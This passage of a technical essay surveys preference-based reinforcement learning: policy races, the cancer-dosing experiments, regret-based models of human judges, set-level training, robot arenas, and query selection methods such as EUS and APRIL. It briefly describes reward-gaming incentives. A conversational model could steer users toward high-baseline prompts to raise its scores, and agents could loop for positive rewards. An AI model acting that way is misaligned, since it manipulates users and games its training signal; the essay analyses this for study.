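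The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After n runs of each policy, the true share lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of runs needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the observed share's distance from one half. Deciding a single pair at 95% confidence takes 185 runs of each policy if the observed share is 60%, and 738 if it is 55%. A race requires more runs because its conclusions must hold for many pairs at once. With seven policies, δ = 0.2 and the limit of 100 runs from the cancer experiments, the basic version can separate two policies only if one wins at least about 73% of the time. The experiments used a less cautious refinement, but many of their races probably ended with close pairs undecided.

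There are many more comparisons than runs. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so one generation involves 21 × 9 = 189 comparisons with three runs per policy, and up to 210,000 with 100 runs per policy. A person could get the same guarantee by comparing each run only once, but even 185 comparisons for one pair of policies would be most of what the Paris group had in mind for the whole task.

Wirth and colleagues also point out that the method can't reuse its answers to evaluate a new policy, because that policy hasn't been compared with any other, whereas a utility function can score it immediately. Busa-Fekete and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested that, if the judge were a human expert or a slow simulator, one could train a model to imitate the judge's answers, much as a reward model does, and use it for some of the comparisons.

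### The cancer results

Comparisons cost nothing in the experiments, because the judge was the rule for comparing treatments that the Marburg and Darmstadt researchers had used before. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave each learning method 5,000 simulated courses of treatment and then tested the resulting policy on 300 virtual patients, repeating the whole process 100 times. These are the death rates:

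| Method | Learned from | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between policies | Comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Earlier method of Fürnkranz and colleagues | Comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| The same evolutionary search with rewards | Numeric rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Numeric rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best fixed dose | – | 31.8% | 76.6% |
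| Random doses | – | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The earlier cancer studies lacked a fair test of comparisons against numeric rewards, and the first and third rows come closest to one. Both used the same search method, with settings the researchers had tuned for the version with rewards. Comparisons did clearly better at six months and slightly better at twelve. The gap may have narrowed because the rule treats two deaths as incomparable, so at a death rate of 70% about half of all comparisons contain no information.

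The test is still not neutral, because the rule puts survival before all else, while the reward function weighs it against tumour size and toxicity. In a version of the simulation with fewer deaths, reported in the 2014 paper, the two comparison-based methods had the best survival rates, but their total reward was no better than that of random or fixed doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward function did not express the real objective. That seems right if the objective is survival, and it means that some of the methods' advantage came from being given the right objective.

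### Winning often and doing well on average

A policy can win most of its comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose policy A always yields 5, while policy B yields 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B wins 60% of comparisons but averages 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. A race would keep B, while a method that maximises average reward would keep A. The example can be as extreme as we like. If B instead yields 6 in 99% of runs and −1,000 in the rest, it wins 99% of comparisons and averages about −4.

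Busa-Fekete and colleagues knew that the two rankings can differ, and showed that they agree in some cases, such as when every policy's results follow a normal distribution. The rankings differ when results are lopsided, as when a policy usually does a little better but occasionally fails badly. A is the better policy if the numbers measure how good the results are, but if only their order is meaningful, there is no average to calculate, and "B usually wins" may be all that anyone can say. The Marburg researchers took up comparisons because they distrusted the numbers, so the objection is weaker against them than it first appears.

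Fitting a utility function doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a support vector machine gives each of the three results its own utility and the judge never errs. The judge prefers 6 to 5 and 5 to 0, and the smallest weights that satisfy the margins are 1, 0 and −1. A then has a utility of 0 and B has an average utility of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so B wins again. The algorithm has no information that falling from 5 to 0 is worse than falling from 6 to 5.

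The Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of the gaps, but only from the judge's inconsistency. If the numbers are utilities and the judge follows the formula exactly, the judge picks 6 over 5 only 73% of the time but 5 over 0 more than 99% of the time. Such a judge would choose B in 44% of all comparisons. With enough answers, the model would learn roughly the right utilities and rank A above B. RLHF relies on this assumption about the judge whenever it averages rewards. The assumption is a strong one for rare disasters, because the judge may never see such a disaster.

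A judge can compare policies more easily by seeing several runs of each at once. If the judge adds up the results, B wins 60% of comparisons between single runs, 36% between pairs of runs and 8% between groups of five. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the policy with the higher average becomes increasingly likely to win as the groups grow.

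### Training on sets of answers

Variety is another property that no single answer has. Wang's team gives the example of asking a language model for a random digit. Nobody prefers 3 to 5, but a model that nearly always answers 7 isn't choosing randomly. The usual RLHF objective can't penalise this because it averages the scores of individual answers. If ten answers are equally good, a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that uses all ten.

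Small differences in reward worsen the problem. Under the standard recipe's drift penalty, with β = 0.1, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 higher, it becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the other. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), one of the recent papers that call this result mode collapse, describes how training concentrates a model on a few dominant answers even when many others have comparable rewards. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), models lose variety in meaning as well as in wording. This loss also hampers further training, which relies on the model producing different attempts.

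Wang and colleagues adapted DPO to groups. Ordinary DPO compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Their version averages these changes over all the answers in each group and compares the two averages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 pairs of groups, in which the preferred group contained evenly spread random numbers and the rejected one did not. In 80% of comparisons on test prompts, its choices were more even than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. For short stories, using groups of five raised the quality score given by another AI model from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14. The stories also covered genres more evenly.

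This is good evidence that groups contain information that single answers lack, but it did not involve a judge ranking policies. The researchers built some groups to be better than others, and nobody compared them. The method still scores a group by averaging over its members, so it learns variety from the mix of answers in the preferred groups and does not measure it separately. Groups had no advantage over single answers when the labels for ordinary instructions were accurate, but they did when the labels were noisy, which fits the arithmetic for A and B.

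*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes a simpler approach that still works with single answers. It generates a pool of answers to each prompt and chooses the most unusual one above a quality threshold, rather than the one with the highest reward, as the preferred example for DPO. The Paris group's diversity bonus worked similarly, but it was meant to find out what the judge wanted, whereas this method is meant to produce variety.

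Other methods reward the set directly. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes set reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers, a function scores them together and every answer receives the same credit. An answer that adds nothing therefore gets as much credit as the one that made the set good. *SPIRAL* (2026) deals with this by scoring many smaller subsets, subtracting the average score from each, and giving each answer the mean result of the subsets that contain it. For example, if the pairs among three answers score 1 for {x, y}, 3 for {x, z} and 2 for {y, z}, the average is 2 and the results are −1, +1 and 0. Answer x then gets 0, y gets −0.5 and z gets +0.5.

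Deciding how to score a set of answers is harder. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the score is quality multiplied by diversity, the best policy no longer maximises quality, because the model gives some worse answers for being different. This may be acceptable for stories but not for medical advice. The paper traces work on sets of answers back to recommender systems, where ten near-identical films make a poor list.

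These methods recover the idea that a policy has qualities that no single run reveals. But most of them score the set of runs with a formula, and a formula for variety doesn't address rare disasters. They also seem to have reached the idea independently of the earlier work. Wang's team credits Christiano's 2017 paper with introducing RLHF and cites neither Akrour nor Busa-Fekete.

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) comes closer to the early methods. The algorithm shifts all of a policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, pairs runs from the original policy with runs from the shifted one, and uses the judge's preferences to estimate which policy is better and by how much. It then updates the policy accordingly. Like the Marburg race, it needs no reward model, but it uses each batch of answers for only one small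 step.

### Public arenas

Comparing whole policies is now most common in evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking of models.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to robot arms at seven universities. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, runs two unidentified policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, says which was better and why, and scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100. Matching the starting positions means that a preference can only be about the behaviour, a property that was lost in Christiano's clips. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses the same kind of blind comparison for videos of simulated robots, and found that people judged more accurately when they had to explain their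 choice in writing.

RoboArena ranked seven policies from 612 comparisons, but about 100 were enough for a good ranking. Those 100 amount to about five per pair of policies, far below the hundreds that a Hoeffding bound requires for a close pair. The guarantee is weaker, but the method also gets more information from each comparison. It fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model with one overall score per policy, so a win against one rival is also evidence about how the policy compares with the others. A comparison on a task that is impossible for both policies reveals little about either, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, which improved the ranking.

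To check the ranking, the team ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total, and calculated each policy's average progress. The ranking from comparisons matched these averages better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. For these robots, the policies that won most often were also roughly the best on average, so the problem with A and B largely did not arise. The votes also contained information that the averages lacked, because evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently.

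We shouldn't expect the same for rare disasters. A run can't score below 0 for progress, and a trained operator tests every new policy for dangerous behaviour before it enters the pool. Each vote also still compares a single run of each policy. Chatbot arenas have the same limitation. A model that gives a slightly more pleasing answer nine times in ten and a harmful one the tenth time could rank first, unless voters both notice the harmful answers and can express how much worse they are.

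## What a comparison says about single actions and short clips

A vote in an arena shows which of two policies did better, but not which actions made the difference. That is enough to rank policies, but an agent that is still learning has to change particular actions, and a comparison of two 50-step runs gives it only one preference for 100 actions. As Wirth put it in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), nobody knows which decisions are responsible for the preference.

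This is the temporal credit assignment problem. The Paris group avoided it by learning one utility for a whole run, and the Marburg race by ranking policies. But most standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for every step, so a method that uses them has to divide the credit among the steps. The simplest way is to divide it equally. According to Wirth and colleagues, one of the Darmstadt methods assumed that each step contributed equally to the result. It therefore needed fewer comparisons, but the assumption is false in many tasks, such as chess, where a player can lose a game with one bad move out of forty.

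### Testing one action at a time

Cheng and colleagues took a more careful approach in 2011, which Fürnkranz and colleagues developed further the following year. Preference-based policy iteration works out the value of an action by experiment:

1. The algorithm picks a sample of states, such as patients with particular tumour sizes and levels of toxicity.
2. In each state it tries every available action several times. After that first action, the agent follows its current policy until the run ends. Researchers call these trial runs roll-outs.
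3. For each pair of actions, the algorithm compares the roll-outs. If one action does significantly better in a statistical test, it records a preference for that action in that state.
4. It trains one classifier per pair of actions on these preferences, and their votes define a new policy.
5. The algorithm returns to step 2 with the new policy. In the cancer experiments it stopped after ten rounds at most, or earlier if the policy had almost stopped changing.

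The two sets of roll-outs start from the same state and follow the same policy after the first step, so any consistent difference between them must come from the first action. The result still depends on the current policy, because an action that works only with skilful follow-up will look poor while the agent is unskilled. This is one reason to repeat the cycle.

Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their pairwise method with an older one that learns only from states where a single action is significantly better than all the others. They used two standard problems, balancing a pendulum on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and gave the agent 3, 5, 9 or 17 strengths of push to choose from. With more choices, neighbouring actions become nearly equivalent and a clearly best action becomes rare. On the pendulum with nine actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled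 states and the new one 78%. From an average state, the older method extracted about two of the 36 possible preferences and the new one about 20. As the number of actions grew, the new method's success rate stayed roughly constant and the older method's fell.

This is good evidence that comparisons between mediocre actions are worth keeping, but it is little evidence about human judges, because in these two tests the algorithm compared actions by their average numeric reward. The cancer experiments did compare whole treatments, using a formula to make ten comparisons for each pair of doses in each state. With six pairs of doses, even one state for each of the 1,000 simulated patients would require 60,000 comparisons per round, which is too many for a doctor to make.

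Comparing only two random actions per state doesn't solve the problem, because the agent learned about as much from each preference but needed more roll-outs. Ten roll-outs of single actions yield up to 20 preferences if they cover all five actions in two states, but only five if they cover two actions in each of five states.

The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which Fürnkranz and colleagues called a strong prerequisite. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do without one because of the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent can use this equation to pass information from later states to earlier ones. The researchers wanted to do the same with preferences but had no equivalent equation, which they described as the key missing link.

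### Feedback that looks ahead

A judge could also evaluate single actions directly, without any roll-outs, but then we need to know what the judge means. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrated this with chess annotations, which have separate symbols for moves and positions. The symbol for a position describes how good it is for the player, while the symbol for a move compares it with the alternatives. A brilliant move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat, and the position after it may still be bad. A weak move may miss a quick checkmate and still leave the player comfortably ahead.

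In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) watched people train a simulated robot with rewards. The trainers used the same reward signal to comment on past actions, as the algorithm assumed, and to guide the robot towards what it should do next. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that it could take guidance, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures.

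The TAMER system makes a related assumption about human feedback. Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* introduced it as a way for people without programming skills to train an agent by rewarding it. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's reward and always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. According to the project page at the University of Texas at Austin, it ignores the action's effect on future states, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This makes sense if the trainer has already considered the future when giving the reward. A chess teacher who praises a sacrifice is praising what it leads to, so an agent that also added in later praise would count the same benefit twice.

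Adding up human rewards can also fail more severely, through what Knox and Stone called the problem of positive circuits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. People tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent can step back and forth indefinitely, earning 0.5 on every round trip, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the rewards. With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the step that earns +1 and so reaches the goal. In a later paper, Knox and Stone found that agents could learn from the sum of future human rewards if the task continued after the goal.

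Wirth and colleagues applied these findings to comparisons. If a judge compares only the immediate value of actions, the algorithm cannot trade off a gain in one state against a loss in another. If the judge compares the actions' long-term results, the agent can just take the preferred action in every state. This makes the algorithm's job easy because the judge has already done the difficult part, predicting those results.

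### Two clips with the same sum

Christiano's team made a different assumption in 2017. They predicted people's choices from the summed reward of each clip, ignoring whatever might happen afterward. This is a convenient way to divide the credit, but it conflicts with what the TAMER researchers had assumed about people.

W. Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER, gave a simple counterexample with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). An agent has to reach a goal quickly, so it receives −1 for every step. A judge sees two clips of two steps each.

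| Clip | Steps from goal at start | Steps from goal at end | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |

In clip A the agent moves toward the goal, and in clip B it moves away. The rewards in each clip add up to the same total, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely choose A.

The last column shows the alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed. Regret measures how much worse the agent's prospects became because it did not act in the best possible way. If luck plays no part, it is

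regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the total future reward from a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. In this task V\* is minus the distance to the goal. Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and clip B has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The researchers put the difference in regret into the same logistic formula, which now predicts that people choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98.

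When chance is involved, judging a decision means leaving out good and bad luck. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made money, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. People can judge by outcomes or by decisions, and Knox and colleagues suspected that training or the wording of the question influences which of the two they use.

They also proved that comparisons of sums can lack information an agent needs, no matter how many comparisons it collects. Even a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of the outcomes, as with the policy that usually wins but sometimes fails badly. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet the judge's answers are the same in both cases. A judge who compares decisions would prefer the risky action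 only when the prize is 11.

Another of their proofs applies even to judges who make mistakes. If we add the same constant to the reward for every step, the sums for two clips of equal length change by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But in the example above, adding 2 turns −1 per step into +1 per step, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Christiano's team removed this problem by making all episodes equally long, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly why equal-length episodes are so common.

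Regret-based comparisons contain enough information to find the best policies, but the proof assumes unlimited comparisons from a judge who can recognise the best actions. This is a demanding assumption when the judge has not mastered the task. It is also unclear what future behaviour a real judge assumes when making a comparison. A chess position may be winning for a grandmaster but hopeless for the program that has to play on, and preference-based policy iteration would therefore rate it lower.

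### A delivery game with human judges

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watch a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these amounts by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

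Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, while the summed-reward model assigned 54%. The improvement is modest, and neither model describes people very well. A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

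The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers. With roughly 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually performed slightly better. The team had collected part of the data specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that part, that model did worse than driving at random.

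This evidence comes from one small game, designed by the people who proposed the regret model, and the players knew the rewards in advance. It seems strong enough to show that people consider what could happen after a clip ends. It doesn't show that regret is the right formula for other tasks, and Knox and colleagues don't claim that regret describes people universally.

The main obstacle to using regret on a larger scale is the amount of computation it takes. Calculating regret requires finding the best possible behaviour under the reward function being learned, and this changes with every update. In the delivery game, the researchers approximated it with a set of policies computed beforehand. Such a set would be harder to prepare for a language model.

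### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on summed reward work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The regret of a clip is itself a sum over steps. Each step contributes its advantage with the sign reversed, where the advantage of an action is

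A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

and Q\*(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An algorithm that fits a sum to people's answers will therefore learn these numbers and call them rewards.

The mistake is fairly harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages. An agent that maximises the sum can therefore get at most 0, by taking the best action each time. It learns the same policy as it would from the true reward, whatever the discount factor. It also learns faster, because the advantage immediately shows whether each action was good. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents learned more quickly from advantages estimated from 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward.

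The comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward. Adding 1.5 to every step in the example leaves each clip as likely to be preferred as before. But a step towards the goal now has a reward of 1.5 and a step away has −0.5, so a round trip totals 1. The agent will go back and forth forever, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. A shift in the other direction gives every loop a negative total reward, so the agent ends the episode as soon as possible, even when it should keep going.

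Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid worlds with simulated judges. They compared agents that maximised the sum of learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest advantage, as TAMER would. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the best available loop correctly predicted which would do better. The mistake rarely mattered in these tests, but when it did, the cause was usually a spurious incentive to finish or avoid finishing. Including clips that continued past the end of an episode, with every extra step worth 0, moved the zero point closer to its correct position and helped considerably.

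### Where the two runs start

The formula for regret also shows when summed reward is good enough. If both runs start in the same state, V\*(start) is the same for both and cancels. If both continue until the task ends, V\*(end) is 0. If luck also plays no part, only the sums are left, and the two models agree. The early groups mostly worked under these conditions because they compared whole runs and usually assumed a common starting state. Short clips from different places satisfy neither condition.

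In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between runs from different starting states. Their survey also covers Christiano's method, which accepted such comparisons but did not correct for the different starting states.

Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag (2014) offered at least a partial remedy in *Direct Value Learning*. They learned a utility for states without a judge, by letting a car roll down from its goal on a hilltop and assuming that each state was worse than the one before. They then had to compare actions the agent had taken in different states, but when one state is much better to begin with, the comparison hardly reflects the action. So they compared only actions from nearby states, typically within 5 to 10% of the width of the state space, and used the change in utility rather than its final level. Subtracting the starting value in this way is close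 to what the regret model does.

RLHF for language models went back to a common start. People compare answers to the same prompt, so nobody has to decide whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation. The price is that scores for different prompts have no common zero. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

fits the comparisons equally well for any choice of c(x). Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two answers to another score 7 and 6. We can't conclude that the worst answer to the second prompt is better than the best answer to the first. A neural network may well give similar prompts similar baselines, but nothing in the comparisons requires it to.

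This does little harm in the standard recipe. The best policy under the drift penalty depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and DPO relies on the same cancellation. The missing zero matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to discard all training examples below a certain score. It would also matter in a long conversation, where each new user message creates a new prompt and the model's replies influence what the user writes next. A model trained to maximise the sum of its scores could gain by steering users towards prompts with a high c(x), whether or not its answers were good.

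Developers have mostly avoided this by treating each reply as a separate task. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since rewards are meant to be added up over the whole task. If the scores are advantages, it is correct, because the model should then choose the reply with the highest score without counting later scores. The code is the same under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation is attractive, but the researchers did not test it on a language model. It also assumes that annotators consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, which they may not do if they see one reply at a time.

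### Credit within an answer

Treating a reply as one action hides the original problem without solving it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the InstructGPT recipe the reward model scores the reply only after the last token. A comparison of two 300-token answers does not show which sentence was wrong.

DPO's implied reward splits into one number per token, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. But a comparison of complete answers constrains only the total. Suppose that β = 1 and training quadruples the probability of an answer's first half and halves that of its second. The total is ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Doubling the probability of the first half and leaving the second unchanged gives the same total, so one comparison cannot distinguish the two cases.

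Comparing answers that share a beginning would narrow this down. A partial answer is a state, and several continuations from it are roll-outs, so preference-based policy iteration could in principle work almost unchanged. A language model can restart from any partial text, so it already provides the simulator that Fürnkranz and colleagues considered a strong requirement. The number of comparisons is still a problem. Testing four versions (six pairs) of each sentence in a ten-sentence answer, with ten comparisons per pair, takes 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 comparisons. No annotator would do that for one answer, but a program that checks the final result of a calculation could.

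## How early methods chose the next comparison to ask for

No person will answer 600 questions about a single reply, so a method that relies on human judges has to choose its questions carefully. The Paris group borrowed its approach from preference elicitation, which selects questions whose answers are expected to lead to a better decision. Wilson's group drew on active learning and chose questions whose answers were expected to change the algorithm's estimates. The two criteria often select the same question, but not always.

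### What an answer is worth

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) worked on advice about prenatal testing. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome during pregnancy, but both could cause a miscarriage, and the more accurate test carried the higher risk. Whether to take a test therefore depended on how a woman felt about each possible outcome. Doctors often used the same utilities for everyone, which had led to a recommendation to test all women over 35. But asking each woman about every outcome was impractical, because the model contained more than 70 and the usual method needed a series of questions about hypothetical gambles for each one.

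Their program starts with a probability distribution over the woman's utilities, which it can estimate from earlier patients. Let θ be this distribution and EU(x; θ) the expected utility of option x. If the program had to give its advice now, it could achieve

EU\*(θ) = maxₓ EU(x; θ).

A question q has several possible answers r. Each answer would change the distribution to θ|r, and might change which option is best. The average result after hearing the answer is the expected posterior utility,

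EPU(q; θ) = Σᵣ P(r; θ) EU\*(θ|r),

and the expected value of information is the improvement, EPU(q; θ) − EU\*(θ). The program asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops once the utility it expects to lose by acting on incomplete knowledge falls below a threshold.

Under this definition, a question can be worthless even if the program is very unsure of the answer. If the same test is best under every utility function that is still plausible, the woman's answer will not change the advice. Chajewska and her co-authors also proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable gamble to ask about is always at a point where two courses of action are equally good.

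Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out a flaw in choosing questions by looking only one question ahead. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one is worth 10 if the user likes both of its features and −20 otherwise. The user likes each feature with probability ½, independently of the other. The risky option's expected utility is ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 20 = −12.5. Learning that the user likes one feature raises it only to −5, so the system would still choose the safe option. Asking about either feature alone therefore has no value, and a method that looks one question ahead would ask nothing. But a system that asked about both would find a quarter of the time that the risky option is worth 10, an average gain of 2.5.

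Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole conversation. He treated the user's utility function as a hidden state and gave every question a penalty, so that the system weighs the effort of further questions against the better decision they might produce. This plan is very hard to compute because the possible utilities and gambles are both continuous. One-step selection remained the common approach, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) still uses it as the simpler alternative.

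### The best pair to recommend is also the best pair to ask about

Calculating the expected posterior utility takes a lot of computation even one step ahead, because the system has to update its beliefs and search all the options again for every pair of options and every possible answer. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) found a shortcut by considering which options a shop should display.

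A shop often shows several products and lets the customer pick one. The expected utility of selection (EUS) of a set S is the average utility of whatever the customer picks. For a customer with utility u who never picks wrongly, it is

EUS(S; θ) = E[max u(x) for x in S],

where the average is over the utility functions that the customer might have.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, use an example with four laptops to show that the best pair to display can differ from the two individually best products. One laptop is fast but has hardly any battery life, one is slow but lasts a long time, and two are compromises. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. Each compromise has an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.525 for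 each extreme. But showing the two compromises gives an expected utility of selection (EUS) of only 0.6, while showing the two extremes gives an EUS of 1, because every customer finds their ideal laptop.

A display is also a question, since the customer's choice reveals something about what the customer wants. We might expect a conflict between showing good products and showing informative ones, but the set with the highest EUS also has the highest expected posterior utility. For a customer who never errs, the proof takes three steps:

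1. For any set S, EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S). After the customer picks an item, the system can always recommend that item, and it may know of a better one.
2. Replace each item in S with the best recommendation the system could make if the customer picked that item, and call the new set T(S). Then EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S), because a customer who chooses directly from these recommendations does at least as well as one who lets the system choose among them.
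3. Let S\* be the set with the highest EUS. For any other set S of the same size, EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S\*) ≤ EPU(S\*), so no such set is a better question than S\*.

A pair can be the best question without being the best display. Any two of the laptops make an equally good question, because either choice reveals the type of customer, but only one pair is the best display. The theorem also holds for a customer who errs at a constant rate, and approximately for one whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

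With n products, searching for the set with the highest EUS takes about 1/n as much computation as searching for the one with the highest expected posterior utility. A faster method builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that raises EUS most. If the set is a pair and the customer never errs, this method guarantees at least 75% of the best possible value. In the laptop example, it chooses a compromise laptop first and reaches 0.8. On a database of 187 rental apartments, finding the best set of three took 98 seconds by exhaustive search and 0.07 seconds item by item. When each question offered a pair, the faster method found a simulated tenant's favorite apartment after roughly 10 to 15 questions, almost as few as the exact method needed.

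*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), a summary of their results, has the subtitle "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" Exploration means trying something to learn from it, and exploitation means using what one already knows. The subtitle is correct for the next question but not for a whole conversation, because both quantities take only the next answer into account. They would still fail on Boutilier's risky option with two features.

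### A worked example

Suppose an agent believes that the judge has one of two utility functions, each with probability ½. The best behaviour the judge has seen is worth 5 under both. The agent has found three new candidate behaviours, a, b and c, and can ask the judge to compare one of them with the current best.

| Candidate | Worth under utility 1 | Worth under utility 2 | Expected utility | EUS with current best | Gap between utilities | Information in the answer |
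|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 bits |
| b | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7 | 7 | 1 bit |
| c | 7 | −20 | −6.5 | 6 | 27 | 1 bit |

A greedy agent shows *a* because it has the highest expected utility. The judge will prefer *a* to the current best under either utility function, so *a* is sure to be an improvement, but the judge's answer won't help the agent learn which function is correct.

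EUS favors b. Under utility 1 the judge picks b, worth 9, and under utility 2 the judge keeps the current best, worth 5, so the average is 7. The same calculation for c gives (7 + 5) / 2 = 6, no better than a. It doesn't matter how bad c might be, because the judge can reject it.

An agent that looks for the largest disagreement about utility shows c, because the two utility functions differ by 27 points on it. But most of that disagreement is about how terrible c might be, and the agent would never choose c under utility 2. An agent that only maximizes information has no reason to prefer b or c. If the judge never errs, the answer about either one reveals the correct utility function and so provides exactly one bit.

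How an agent measures disagreement can affect which comparison it asks for. Christiano used an ensemble of reward models and measured disagreement between their predicted choices, not their utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first function gives b a 98% chance of beating the current best, and the second gives it 5%. For c, the chances are 88% and 0%, so this measure would narrowly favor b. But if we multiplied all the utilities by ten, the predictions would be almost exactly 100% and 0% for both candidates, and the measure would no longer separate them.

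An agent can also reasonably be indifferent between b and c. If it can switch to any candidate after hearing the answer, they are equally good questions, because in both cases it would choose b under utility 1 and a under utility 2, for an average of 7.5. EUS separates b from c because it counts only behaviour that the judge has seen. This restriction is sensible if the judge may stop at any moment and keep the best result so far, but it makes less sense if the agent already has a list of good alternatives.

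Requiring every pair to include the current best also means that the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the agent can choose both options. When the agent can choose both, the best pair is a and b. Its EUS is (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5, which equals its expected posterior utility. Step 2 of the proof produces this pair even from the poor question "current best or c?", because a is the best option after one answer and b is the best after the other.

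### APRIL

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues replaced the diversity bonus of their first method with an approximation of EUS. Instead of relying on one set of weights w, they considered every set of weights consistent with the judge's answers. If μ describes a new run and μ\* the best run so far, then

EUS(μ) = E[max(w · μ, w · μ\*)].

This favors novel runs without adding a separate bonus for novelty. A run through unfamiliar situations might turn out very good or very bad, but the judge can keep the old favorite if the new run is worse, so only the good possibilities add to the score.

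The average is hard to calculate because w may have dozens of dimensions or more. The researchers made two approximations:

1. The new run divides the possible weights into those that rank it above the current best and those that rank it below. APRIL replaces each group with one representative. It finds them by fitting the ranking support vector machine twice, once as if the judge had preferred the new run and once as if the judge had preferred the old one. Call the results w⁺ and w⁻.
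2. The two groups are rarely equally likely. APRIL estimates their probabilities from how easily the support vector machine can fit each imagined answer. If F is the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, a small F means that the answer agrees comfortably with the earlier ones, so the group gets the weight 1/F.

The score of the new run is therefore

(1/F(w⁺)) w⁺ · μ + (1/F(w⁻)) w⁻ · μ\*.

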